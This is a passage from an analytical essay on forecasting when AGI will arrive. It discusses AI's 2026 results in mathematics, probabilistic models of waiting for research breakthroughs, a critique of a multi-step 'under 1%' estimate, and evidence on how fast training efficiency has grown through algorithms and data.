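An older forecast by the mathematician Timothy Gowers was more accurate. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* quotes him predicting that computers would completely revolutionise pure mathematics "during the next century". That was right, but a hundred-year window does little to help someone choose a career or plan a research budget.

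Warnings had appeared by the spring of 2026. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (April 2026) reports that AI models had solved more than half of First Proof, a set of research-level problems, with varying amounts of human help. Anyone still relying on the 2024 survey by then was ignoring a lot of evidence. But this evidence did not point to September, and the strongest model was inside OpenAI, where outsiders could not test it, so Yudkowsky's point about the leading group applies.

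The attempt itself was short. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that it began on 1 September, after OpenAI's researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the agents finished about 88 hours after the first one started. They exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models produce. At the public price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, that much text would cost about $6.5 million.

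If all 10,000 agents worked throughout, they put in 880,000 hours, as much as 440 people working full time for a year. The comparison is rough, because an agent's hour is not equivalent to a mathematician's. But a chance per calendar year was the wrong measure, because the problem received more attempts in four days in September 2026 than in many earlier years.

Mathematicians dispute who deserves the credit. Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and OpenAI denies having seen that work (Live Science, *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, 2026). If Buckmaster is right, the agents had more human help than OpenAI's account suggests. The 2054 forecast still looks far too late, because he and Alpöge were also relying heavily on AI.

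### Results about algorithms

Some of the results that followed were about algorithms, so they are closer to the kind of idea that AGI may need. On 5 October, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two assumptions that computer scientists had used for years to argue that other problems were hard.

The 3SUM problem is to find out whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The obvious good method takes about *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers, and researchers had assumed that no method could lower the exponent below 2. The new method lowers it to 1.9992. The other problem, all-pairs shortest paths, is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network. Its exponent fell from 3 to 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which the two authors then simplified and strengthened.

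These theoretical breakthroughs have almost no direct practical value. For a list of a billion numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves less than 2% of the steps, even if the new method has no extra overhead. A forecaster should treat the breakthroughs as evidence about how quickly AI can find ideas that human experts missed, not as faster AI software.

On 24 November, OpenAI released a solution to an old problem in linear programming, the task of finding the best plan when every limit and cost is a simple sum, as in scheduling deliveries. OpenAI's AI found a "strongly polynomial" algorithm, an efficient one whose number of steps doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have. It also disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, a related claim about the shapes that linear programming problems define. Huiberts (2026) calls these the two big open problems in optimization in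 *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*

### When the kind of effort changes

At the historical rate for conjectures, there was about a 6% chance that anyone, human or machine, would solve one of the six open Millennium problems between the December 2024 survey and September 2026. If Navier–Stokes had been the only surprise, it could have been luck.

AI settled five famous problems in the eleven weeks from 8 September to 24 November, counting Navier–Stokes, the two hardness assumptions and the two problems in optimization. At the historical rate, we would expect five in that time only if there were about 4,000 open problems of similar standing. Todd adds that AI had solved hundreds of other important problems by October. Luck does not plausibly explain all of this. The historical rate reflects people working with pencils, colleagues and ordinary computers, and by 2026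 much of the work was no longer done that way.

A forecaster can allow for such a change without knowing when it will come. Suppose someone in early 2026 was 90% confident that the old rate still held, which gives about a 3.5% chance per year that one of the six Millennium problems falls, and gave the other 10% to the possibility that AI had raised this chance to 50%. Their overall forecast for the year would have been 8%. After one solution, Bayes' rule would raise their confidence in the faster rate from 10% to about 61%, and their forecast of another solution within a year to about 32%. Someone certain of the old rate would not have changed their estimate of the rate after the first solution.

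The 10% and the 50% are made up, and no historical data could have supplied them. This part of Popper's argument still holds. Statistics can estimate how often breakthroughs come under familiar conditions, but they can't predict a new method of discovery, which is itself future knowledge.

The same problem affects any estimate for AGI based on seventy years of human research. AI systems that look for the missing idea could find it much sooner than that record suggests. Research effort can also collapse, which would make the estimate too optimistic. Egypt's builders raised the height of the tallest structure to 146.5 metres within about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

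The example of mathematics may also lead us to overestimate how much AI can speed up the search for AGI. A computer took 17 hours to translate the Navier–Stokes proof into Lean and check it. Testing a new idea for training AI may require a large and expensive experiment, and ten thousand agents proposing such ideas would still have to share the available computers.

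## Waiting for several breakthroughs

AGI may need several more breakthroughs. Suppose it needs *k*, and researchers can start on each one only after finding the one before. If breakthroughs arrive at random at an average rate of *h* per year, each wait averages 1/*h* years and the whole series averages *k*/*h* years.

The spread of the total wait grows more slowly than its average, because long and short waits partly cancel out. Each wait has a variance of 1/*h*², and the variances of independent waits add up, so the total has a variance of *k*/*h*² and a standard deviation of √*k*/*h*.

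The table uses *h* = 0.5, or one breakthrough every two years on average. The number of breakthroughs in five years then averages 2.5 and follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of random events. The last column is the chance of at least *k* breakthroughs in five years.

| Breakthroughs needed (*k*) | Average wait | Standard deviation | 90% range | Chance within five years |
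|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 2 years | 0.1 to 6 years | 92% |
| 5 | 10 years | 4.5 years | 4 to 18 years | 11% |
| 20 | 40 years | 8.9 years | 27 to 56 years | Almost zero |

Someone who knew *k*, the number of breakthroughs needed, could predict the completion of a long series more precisely, relative to the average wait, than the arrival of a single breakthrough. The wait for one breakthrough has a standard deviation equal to its average, while the wait for twenty has a standard deviation less than a quarter of its average. Short and long waits partly offset each other, as early and late deaths do for a life insurer.

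But nobody knows *k*. A forecaster who thinks 1, 5 and 20 are equally likely has to average the last column, which gives a 34% chance of arrival within five years. About 89% of the variance in their arrival date comes from not knowing *k*, and the other 11% comes from luck in the timing of discoveries. The rate *h* matters less than *k*. Doubling *h* raises the five-year chance from 34% to 52%, and halving *h* lowers it to 24%.

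These beliefs also give AGI a 52% chance of arriving in the first decade, 14% in the second, 5% in the third and 14% in the fourth. The chance dips in the third decade because AGI would probably arrive earlier if five breakthroughs are enough and later if it takes twenty. Five years without AGI would cut the forecaster's belief in *k* = 1 from 33% to 4%, assuming no other sign of progress, and the chance of AGI arriving in the following five years would be 27%. In Davidson's calendar-year method, five years without AGI would change the forecast very little.

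Whether one breakthrough every two years is realistic depends on what counts as one. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a blog post from May 2026, Scott Alexander lists six landmarks on the way to today's language models:

- neural networks (1950s)
- networks with several layers (1967)
- modern deep learning (2010)
- the transformer, the design behind language models (2017)
- chatbots trained on human feedback (2022)
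- models that reason step by step before answering (2024)

That is three landmarks in the sixteen years after 2010, or about one every five years. At that rate, five more would take 25 years or so. A forecaster who also counts smaller ideas gets a higher *h*, but then has to count the smaller missing ideas in *k* as well. Counting every clever trick of the past decade in *h* but only two or three big missing ideas in *k* would make AGI look too close.

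### Searching in parallel

If no breakthrough depends on another, five teams can each look for a different one at the same time, and AGI arrives when the last team succeeds. At first, successes come at a rate of 5*h*, so the first takes 0.4 years on average. The next takes 0.5 years because only four teams are still searching, and the others take 0.67, 1 and 2 years. The total is about 4.6 years instead of 10, and the chance of finishing within five years rises from 11% to 65%. Twenty breakthroughs would take twenty teams 7.2 years instead of 40.

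Most of this gain comes from extra effort. Each of the five teams is as productive as the whole field was when it worked on one breakthrough at a time. If the existing field splits into five equal teams instead, and each team that succeeds joins the others, the average goes back to ten years. If successful teams stop work, it is almost 23 years. So a parallel search saves time only if there are more researchers to employ, or if some of them would have been in each other's way on a single problem. (Several projects looking for the same breakthrough are a different case, because only the first success matters.)

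One model in Epoch AI's review of forecasting models estimates when someone could copy an entire human brain in software. This would require enough computing power, a project with the money to pay for it, good enough brain scans and the neuroscience to interpret them. The model's forecast is the date when the last of the four arrives, and its median was 2064. The model treats the four as independent, but better scanning would probably speed up neuroscience. If the four tend to arrive early or late together, the last one arrives sooner on average than the model suggests.

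### Counting past insights

In 2018 a research group called the Median Group tried to base this kind of forecast on history. It listed the major technical insights behind modern AI, some from as far back as China's Han dynasty. Users of its interactive model guess what share of the insights needed for AGI has already been found, and the model extends the historical pace of discovery to project when that share will reach 100%.

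The Median Group defined an insight as an advance in understanding that lets AI do more without using more resources, such as computing power, according to a passage quoted in *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model*, a forum post. According to Epoch AI, the group estimated the pace of insights by fitting a straight line to discoveries since 1945 that seemed at least as important as the LSTM, a 1997 neural-network design that can retain information over long sequences.

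The result depends heavily on the user's guess about the share of insights already found. If insights arrived steadily from 1945 to 2025 and researchers had found 90% of them by then, the rest would take about nine years at that rate. If they had found half, the rest would take 80 years, and if they had found 10%, 720 years.

Users can also choose a Pareto distribution, which leaves a substantial chance that the missing insights greatly outnumber the known ones. Epoch AI summarised the model's output as a 4% chance of AGI by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, with a median after 3000, although it interpolated some of these values. The median is so late because the distribution has a long tail, not because of any evidence in the historical list.

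Epoch AI's staff gave the model a weight of only 0.03. They noted that the straight line could be too optimistic if researchers found the easiest insights first, or too pessimistic if growing investment speeds up discovery. The list also probably undercounts the insights of the 2010s, because it was made in 2018 and people usually learn which ideas were important years later.

AGI might not depend on identifiable insights. According to Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, engineers sometimes solve a hard problem through an "aha" moment and sometimes by grinding away until there is nothing left to do. If the rest of the way to AGI is a grind, *k* is zero, but the wait could still be long.

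Evidence on whether AI has already raised *h* is mixed. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) found a clear change of pace in mathematics and in the discovery of software vulnerabilities, but not in public records of algorithm optimisation. Two of those records, for training a small language model and for recognising images, already included contributions from language models. The paper calls the lack of a clear change in these records puzzling, because another team had reported in January that a simple AI method beat the best known results on all five optimisation problems it tried, at trivial cost. Such records mostly track small improvements, so they are weak evidence about how often big ideas arrive.

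### Multiplying the chances of many steps

A forecaster can also list everything that has to happen, not only the insights, and multiply the probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, an entry in an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. The paper's milestone is demanding because it requires AI to be doing nearly all valuable work by 2043, including physical work, at a large scale and for no more than about $25 an hour.

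| Requirement | Chance by 2043, if the earlier steps succeed |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not delay it past 2043 | 70% |
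| AI itself does not cause such a delay | 90% |
| Wars do not | 70% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not | 95% |

The product is 0.4%.

They base the 60% for algorithms partly on past disappointments. After more than a decade of work, the OpenWorm project still could not make a simulated worm with 302 neurons crawl or eat. Of the 31 predictions they collected about self-driving cars, 27 had failed and the other four were not yet due. The second step is hard because learning to drive takes slow and expensive practice in the real world, whereas an AI can play millions of games of Go in a few hours.

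Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give the cost step the lowest probability. They estimate that the brain performs 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second, at least a million times Moravec's figure. They are very unsure how much computation AGI would need and allow for 10,000 times more or less. But they think current hardware is about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain and expect it to improve at most about 100-fold within fifteen years.

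Their forecast of "under 1%" is low mainly because of steps other than software, so it is not a forecast of when AGI software will arrive. The probabilities of the two software steps multiply to 24%, those of the three steps on costs, robots and production to 4.4%, and those of avoiding the five possible delays to 38%. If both software steps were certain, the total would still be only 1.7%. For software that can do nearly all intellectual work, at any price and without robots, their numbers imply about 24%, or 9% if all five delays apply in full.

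Multiplying the probabilities of ten uncertain steps tends to give a small number, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge. The ten probabilities would have to average about 79% for the product to reach 10%, and 93% for it to reach 50%. A forecaster can make almost any event look unlikely, including one that later happens, by dividing it into enough stages. Yudkowsky calls this error the multiple-stage fallacy.

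Multiplying the separate chances of several steps gives too low a total if success at one step makes the next more likely. Suppose each of ten steps has a 50% chance when considered alone. If they are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is about 0.1%. But if success at each step raises the chance of the next to 90%, the total is about 19%. Multiplication gives the right answer only if each chance assumes that every earlier step has succeeded. Such chances are hard to estimate because it is easy to slip back into thinking about the present world.

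Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they did take this into account. In a world that already has AGI, they expect companies to build chip factories and power plants far faster than now, so their 46% for production is well above what they would otherwise give. They also expect more regulation and a greater risk of war in that world, which lowers their overall estimate. They say their steps are general enough to cover alternative routes, since they apply to any algorithm and assume only that AGI will run on electrically powered chips from expensive factories.

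Trade-offs are harder to deal with. Suppose AGI needs a 10,000-fold improvement in total, and hardware and algorithms are each equally likely to improve 10-, 100- or 1,000-fold. The chance that they reach the total is 67%. If the forecaster requires each of them to improve at least 100-fold, the chance falls to 44%, because this excludes cases where one improves enough to make up for the other. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders avoid this mistake within the cost step by combining a range of software needs with a range of hardware progress. But they give robots a separate step, even though cleverer software could probably work with clumsier robots.

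The five delays have a similar weakness. For the depression step, the paper puts the chance of a depression at about 10% over twenty years and assumes that half of all such depressions would push AGI past 2043. That is reasonable if AGI would otherwise arrive in about 2040. If it would otherwise arrive in 2030, a depression in 2035 would come too late to delay it. The list also has no steps for events that could bring AGI forward, such as a war that leads governments to spend heavily on AI.

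The reply answers the simplest version of the objection, but 0.4% still looks too low, even for this demanding milestone. The method is better at showing where people disagree. Someone who accepts the other nine numbers but thinks the cost step is almost certain to succeed gets 2.5%, or 4.2% if they also remove the robots.

### How many breakthroughs are missing?

Many researchers think *k* is at least one. In a survey published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey predates AI's results in mathematics in the autumn of 2026, and we can't tell from the responses how many ideas the respondents thought were missing.

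Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, is the best-known critic of relying on language models. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported in July that he considers them a dead end. He left Meta to build "world models" at his start-up AMI Labs. These models learn how the physical world behaves to predict the results of actions. In Seoul on 12 October, LeCun pointed out that a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice, yet nobody has built a car that drives itself everywhere. He said that predicting the next word works well for programming and mathematics, but that most information about the real world is much less predictable (IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026)).

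In late November he again argued that training on text alone can never produce human-level intelligence, as IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reported. Even if he is right, the leading models might still become AGI software, because they also learn from images and by trial and error, and a lot of intellectual work involves no driving or handling of objects. He accepts that language models do well at programming and mathematics, which make up much of AI research, so the models could help to find the idea he thinks is missing.

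Google DeepMind researchers divide general intelligence into ten faculties and suggest that AGI should at least match the median person in all of them. Fortune (2026) reported in March that, by their account, models may beat most people at mathematics and factual recall but trail even average people at learning from experience, keeping long-term memories and understanding social situations. Overcoming these three weaknesses may not require three breakthroughs, since one new method might fix both learning and memory, and more training might be enough for social understanding.

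Alexander argues that AGI would not be far off even if it required a new paradigm, meaning a new basic approach. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that whatever has lasted for some time has an even chance of lasting as long again. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so he expects something equally important within about nine more years, with a 25% chance within three. For an advance as big as deep learning, the corresponding figures are sixteen years and five years. He thinks the growing number of researchers will make up for ideas getting harder to find. He also expects little delay after the discovery, because most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT were spent scaling up, and companies now have the computers to do that.

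The rule is crude, and Alexander's list shows how far off it can be. Someone who applied it in 1976, nine years after networks with several layers appeared, would have expected the next landmark by about 1985, but it came in 2010. The rule gives a wait at least that long a chance of about one in five, but such a wait would have ruined most plans that relied on the median.

His argument also assumes that one new paradigm is enough for AGI. If paradigms arrive at a constant rate with a nine-year median wait, the chance of at least one within five years is 32%, but the chance of at least two in that time is only 6%. A sceptic who thinks AGI needs two more advances as big as the transformer can accept his estimate of the rate and still expect a long wait.

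Alexander himself doubts that *k* matters much yet. Language models still improve with scale, so the leading companies have little reason to take a risk on anything else. If the improvement stopped, he thinks they would spend a few confused months trying the alternatives they already have, then continue from there. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, which also leaves little time for a new paradigm.

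The wait after a breakthrough could be even shorter than Alexander expects. In *Foom & Doom 1*, the researcher Steven Byrnes argues that AGI will come from a different paradigm. He thinks taking that paradigm from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence may need only 0 to 30 person-years of research, which thirty people could do in a year. He calls this view unusual and notes that it is wildly different from what happened with language models. If he is right, *k* could fall to zero while the new approach still looked unimpressive.

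Some people looking for new ideas already have plenty of money and computing power. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in November 2025 that AI had returned to an "age of research", in which scale alone was no longer enough. His company Safe Superintelligence has raised $7 billion, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), and in July 2026 it gained access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin computing platform (SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026)). Globes reported in August that the company might soon unveil its first product, but outsiders still didn't know what the product was. If the company's researchers had already found one of the missing ideas, outsiders' estimates of *k* were too high by one.

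## Measuring the speed of algorithmic progress

Researchers can measure how much existing ideas have improved algorithms, though they can't count the ideas still missing. They choose a level of performance and track how the computation needed to train a model to that level changes over time. If reaching a certain test score took 1,000 units of computation in 2021 and 125 in 2024, algorithms became twice as efficient each year on average, because the computation required halved three times in three years.

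Grace's 2013 review covered several decades of progress in chess, Go, physics simulations and two kinds of logic and planning problem. Better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100% as much as better hardware, mostly in small steps that formed a fairly smooth curve. Grace thought these figures were probably optimistic, partly because progress tends to be fast on problems that have good measurements. Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), the OpenAI study of image recognition that Davidson used, quotes Grace's review. It found that matching AlexNet took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year.

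In 2024, a study led by Epoch AI's Anson Ho applied the same idea to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) summarizes the study as finding that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold efficiency gain per year, which most people round to three. It became the standard figure, although it covers only pretraining, the first long stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

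### Newer estimates

Researchers usually estimate the speed of algorithmic progress in one of two ways. They can pick a level of performance, find the AI models that reached it with less and less computation, and fit a trend line to that computation over time. Or they can fit a statistical model to the computation, release date and score of many AI models.

Measuring algorithmic progress requires a measure of performance that stays useful over time, but AI soon reaches the top score on most benchmarks, the standard tests of its abilities. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. Each model has a capability, each benchmark has a difficulty, and the model's expected score depends on the difference between the two. This allows comparisons between models that never took the same test.

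Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used 809 models to separate the progress that all developers shared from the advantages of particular companies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits trend lines to the models that reached each capability level with the least computation so far.

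*The Price of Progress* (2025) measures the cost of running models instead of training them. The price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. The researchers then limited the data to open models, to remove the effect of competition, and adjusted for falling hardware prices. The remaining fall, about threefold a year, is their estimate of algorithmic progress.

| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Range given |
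|---|---|---|---|
| The 2024 study | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64×, on updated data |
| Ho and colleagues | Mostly pretraining, on many benchmarks | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| Mertens and colleagues | Progress shared by all developers, early 2023 to late 2024 | About 3.5× (7.5× in total) | None |
| MIRI | Cheapest training run at each level, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200× for the following year |
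| *The Price of Progress* | Running open models | 3× | 1.5× to 6.8× |

Several of these are close to threefold, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* jokes about a similar agreement among three halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. Two of them are for training and the third is for running a finished model. The essay attributes most of the gain in running models to distillation, training a small model on the output of a larger one.

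DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the training computation, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an article by Ho from February 2026. But somebody had to train the larger model first. Distillation reduces the computation needed to reproduce existing abilities and does little to bring new ones closer. The arrival date depends on how fast algorithms improve for the most capable models, while MIRI's 60-fold figure measures how fast others catch up.

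MIRI's figure is also sensitive to which models the lines start from. A reader of the article's forum version objected that the figure relies mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had reportedly made up for inefficient methods with huge amounts of computation, so almost any later model would look efficient by comparison. With few models at each level, a line can also become implausibly steep. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training computation. At that pace, efficiency would grow 244-million-fold in a year.

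The statistical models have a different problem. Ho's 2024 study assumed that every developer had equally good software at any given time. Ho now calls this "clearly false" and accepts that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower. Mertens and colleagues found that some developers got up to 61 times as much out of their computation as others. Even within one company, a model near the top of the range could be about 40 times as efficient as one near the bottom.

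They also attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to computation, which would leave algorithms a minor role. That share is probably too high. Their best model for the first period is Llama 2 70B, although OpenAI had released the stronger GPT-4 in March 2023. Starting from a weaker model makes the later growth in computation, nearly 5,000-fold, look larger than it was.

Ho's best guess is that efficiency grows tenfold a year, including gains from training after the main run, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Tadepalli pools four estimates, focuses mainly on the cost of running models, and gets 2.5-fold a year, with a range of about 1.5 to 7.5. It seems safe to say that efficiency has at least doubled each year on the tasks that benchmarks cover. The evidence doesn't show whether the figure for frontier models is closer to 3 or to 10.

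### Taking a modern model apart

All of these estimates infer progress from models that developers happened to release. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues test the improvements directly. They trained a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), then put older components back one at a time and measured how much more computation the model needed.

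Most of the differences were small. A newer activation function, the rule that determines how strongly each artificial neuron responds, increased efficiency by 17%. A better way of encoding word order increased it by 44%, and moving the step that keeps signals at a stable size increased it by 87%. Changes to the schedule that controls how fast the model learns increased it by less than 5%.

The gains also did not multiply. Four improvements that together should have made the transformer 3.4 times as efficient made it only 1.3 times as efficient. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would run worse than it did in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so the test exaggerates how much the modern engine contributed.

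Together, the components they tested explained less than a tenfold gain. Adding better data and other improvements from published research still left the total under 100-fold, whereas the 2024 study implied a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

To look for the rest, they trained models of different sizes and found that the advantage of some algorithms grows with scale. A modern transformer trained with 10<sup>15</sup> operations was about 6 times as efficient as one of the older LSTMs. At 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations it was 26 times as efficient. Extending the trend to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, the training budget that the paper uses for 2023, gives these contributions:

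- 352-fold from replacing LSTMs with transformers
- 3.7-fold from "Chinchilla rebalancing", a better split of computation between the size of the model and the amount of data
- 2.6-fold from everything whose benefit does not depend on scale

The product is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, although the paper's abstract gives 6,930-fold. The first two changes account for 88% of the smaller total on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts equally. Better data or many untested small changes might explain the remaining factor of 6.5 between 3,360 and 22,000.

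The weak point is the extrapolation from LSTM experiments that used less than 10<sup>17</sup> operations to about 10<sup>22</sup>. Over that range, a small error in the slope becomes a large error in the result. Researchers have also spent much more time learning to train large transformers well than large LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The evidence that some gains grow with scale is fairly good, but the estimate of 352 could be wrong by a large factor.

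### If a few changes did most of the work

A large part of measured algorithmic progress would then come from adding computing power. In the LSTM comparison, thirty times more computation made the transformer's advantage about four times larger. If that relationship holds, fourfold annual growth in computing power raises the measured advantage about 1.8-fold a year, even without new inventions. Annual growth of only 1.5-fold raises it about 1.2-fold.

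The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the model to process each word. The efficiency of these models relative to LSTMs grows by 63% a year, while they are always about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so their growth rate relative to those is zero. Both figures are correct, but only the comparison with ordinary transformers measures progress beyond methods that developers already have.

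A forecast can easily count the same algorithmic progress twice. For example, a forecaster might estimate that AGI needs 1,000 times more computation with today's algorithms, then reduce that figure using a rate of progress measured against LSTMs. But the estimate already assumes transformers, including their advantage over LSTMs and the growth of that advantage with scale, so only improvements on today's algorithms can reduce it.

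Such ideas may be hard to recognise early. An algorithm that works well at large scale can look unimpressive, or even harmful, in a small experiment, so a researcher may find the right idea and discard it because nobody can spare enough chips for a proper test. Conversely, Alex Paino, who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many changes look good at small scale and then fail at large scale.

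There were two big changes between 2012 and 2023, or roughly one every five or six years, close to the rate in Alexander's list of landmarks. Two events are too few to estimate a rate precisely, but they make a perfectly smooth threefold improvement a year look doubtful as a description of how the ideas arrived.

### Better data and later training

Gundlach and colleagues tested almost nothing related to data, which may be the largest source of efficiency gains they left out. Ho points out that nearly six years separate GPT-2 from DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, it would have risen about a millionfold in that time, but the two models' designs don't look nearly different enough to explain such a large gain.

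The researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that training data changed much more than algorithms did. Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages, while the training data for the newer Qwen3 included vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 would probably do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but no benchmark tests that. On this account, part of the measured gain comes from aiming the training at what benchmarks test, and may not carry over to other intellectual work.

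Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026) reports an experiment that separates the two causes. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a representative public recipe for building a model and a representative public collection of text. They trained models on different combinations of the two and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Six years of better data reduced the computation needed 12-fold, and six years of better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. Together they reduced it only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, far less than the 44-fold expected from multiplying the separate gains.

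These numbers are probably too low for frontier models. The largest runs behind them used 10<sup>19</sup> operations, while the biggest commercial runs have probably passed 10<sup>26</sup>, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Small models have little capacity and benefit most from carefully chosen text. Patel and Han also note that many new designs were valuable mainly because they made huge training runs possible by preventing crashes and instability, and that measuring efficiency on small models misses this benefit completely.

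If data is the main source of progress, the gains may come in many modest steps, but they could also run out. Most of the collections in the experiment are selections from the same archive of web pages, and filtering can improve a fixed archive only so much. Artificially generated text, which Patel and Han did not test, might get around that limit.

The older measures also leave out most post-training, the stage after the main training run in which models learn from human feedback or by trial and error. Developers rarely publish how much computation they spend on it, so outsiders cannot calculate a reliable trend. Anthropic has informally estimated threefold a year but has not explained the estimate. A review of individual post-training methods found that each typically improved performance as much as using 5 to 30 times more training computation would.

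Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, are the clearest case of algorithmic progress. The first ones did as well on some science and mathematics benchmarks as ordinary models trained with about ten times the computation. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* compares this gain, at least on those tests, to the arrival of the transformer. OpenAI could then train GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5 by using a smaller model and putting more effort into post-training.

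The change also shows up in Epoch AI's capabilities index, which uses the scale developed by Ho and colleagues. Non-reasoning models had gained 6 points a year. After the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best models gained 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated 5 November 2026). A forecast that extended the earlier trend would have been too low.

Some of that gain came from shifting computation from training to use, because a reasoning model uses much more computation for each answer. That matters for any milestone with a price limit, such as the expert panel's requirement that AGI cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

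### Steady gains or rare jumps

One reading of this record, from Genewein and colleagues, is that most of the gains came from many small changes that add up. Grace found the same pattern in older software, and the data improvements since 2019 seem to fit it reasonably well. If small changes drive progress, a forecaster can extend the trend for a few years without knowing what the next improvements will be.

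On the other reading, progress depends on rare changes such as the transformer and reasoning models, and steady growth in computing power makes the curve look smooth. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the training time needed to match GPT-2's ability to predict text fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, about 2.5-fold a year. That average fits either reading, because a total measured over seven years can't show whether the gains came evenly.

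Small changes and better data have probably produced a dependable part of the gain, perhaps somewhat under twofold a year at small scale, on Patel and Han's figures. The rest seems to depend on a few big ideas and on the computing power to use them. It is therefore reasonable to extend the trend for two or three years while training runs keep growing, but extending it for fifteen years assumes that researchers will find several more big ideas quickly enough to sustain it. Most of these measurements stop in 2025, too early to show whether AI has since sped up the research.

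### From a speed to a date

Suppose AGI needs 1,000 times the effective compute of today's largest training run. Nobody knows the real gap, so this number is only meant to illustrate how much the speed of progress matters. If computing power grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold a year. The wait is log 1,000 divided by log 12, or about 2.8 years.

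| Yearly gain from software | Wait if computing power grows 4× a year | Wait if it grows 1.5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 years | 17 years |
| 2× | 3.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 3× | 2.8 years | 4.6 years |
| 10× | 1.9 years | 2.6 years |

Fourfold growth is slightly below the recent trend. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Better chips alone provide about 1.5-fold growth, so the last column shows roughly what would happen if developers stopped increasing their budgets.

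While computing power grows fourfold a year, a yearly software gain of 2 rather than 10 delays the forecast by less than a year and a half. The exact speed then matters less than the size of the gap, since a millionfold gap would double every number in the table. If budgets stop growing, the same difference in software gains shifts the forecast by almost four years.

The 2.6 years in the bottom right corner is the least believable number. It combines very fast software progress with slow growth in computing power, and the experiments on scale suggest that this slow growth would hold back software progress. If nobody improved on today's methods, the wait would be 17 years.

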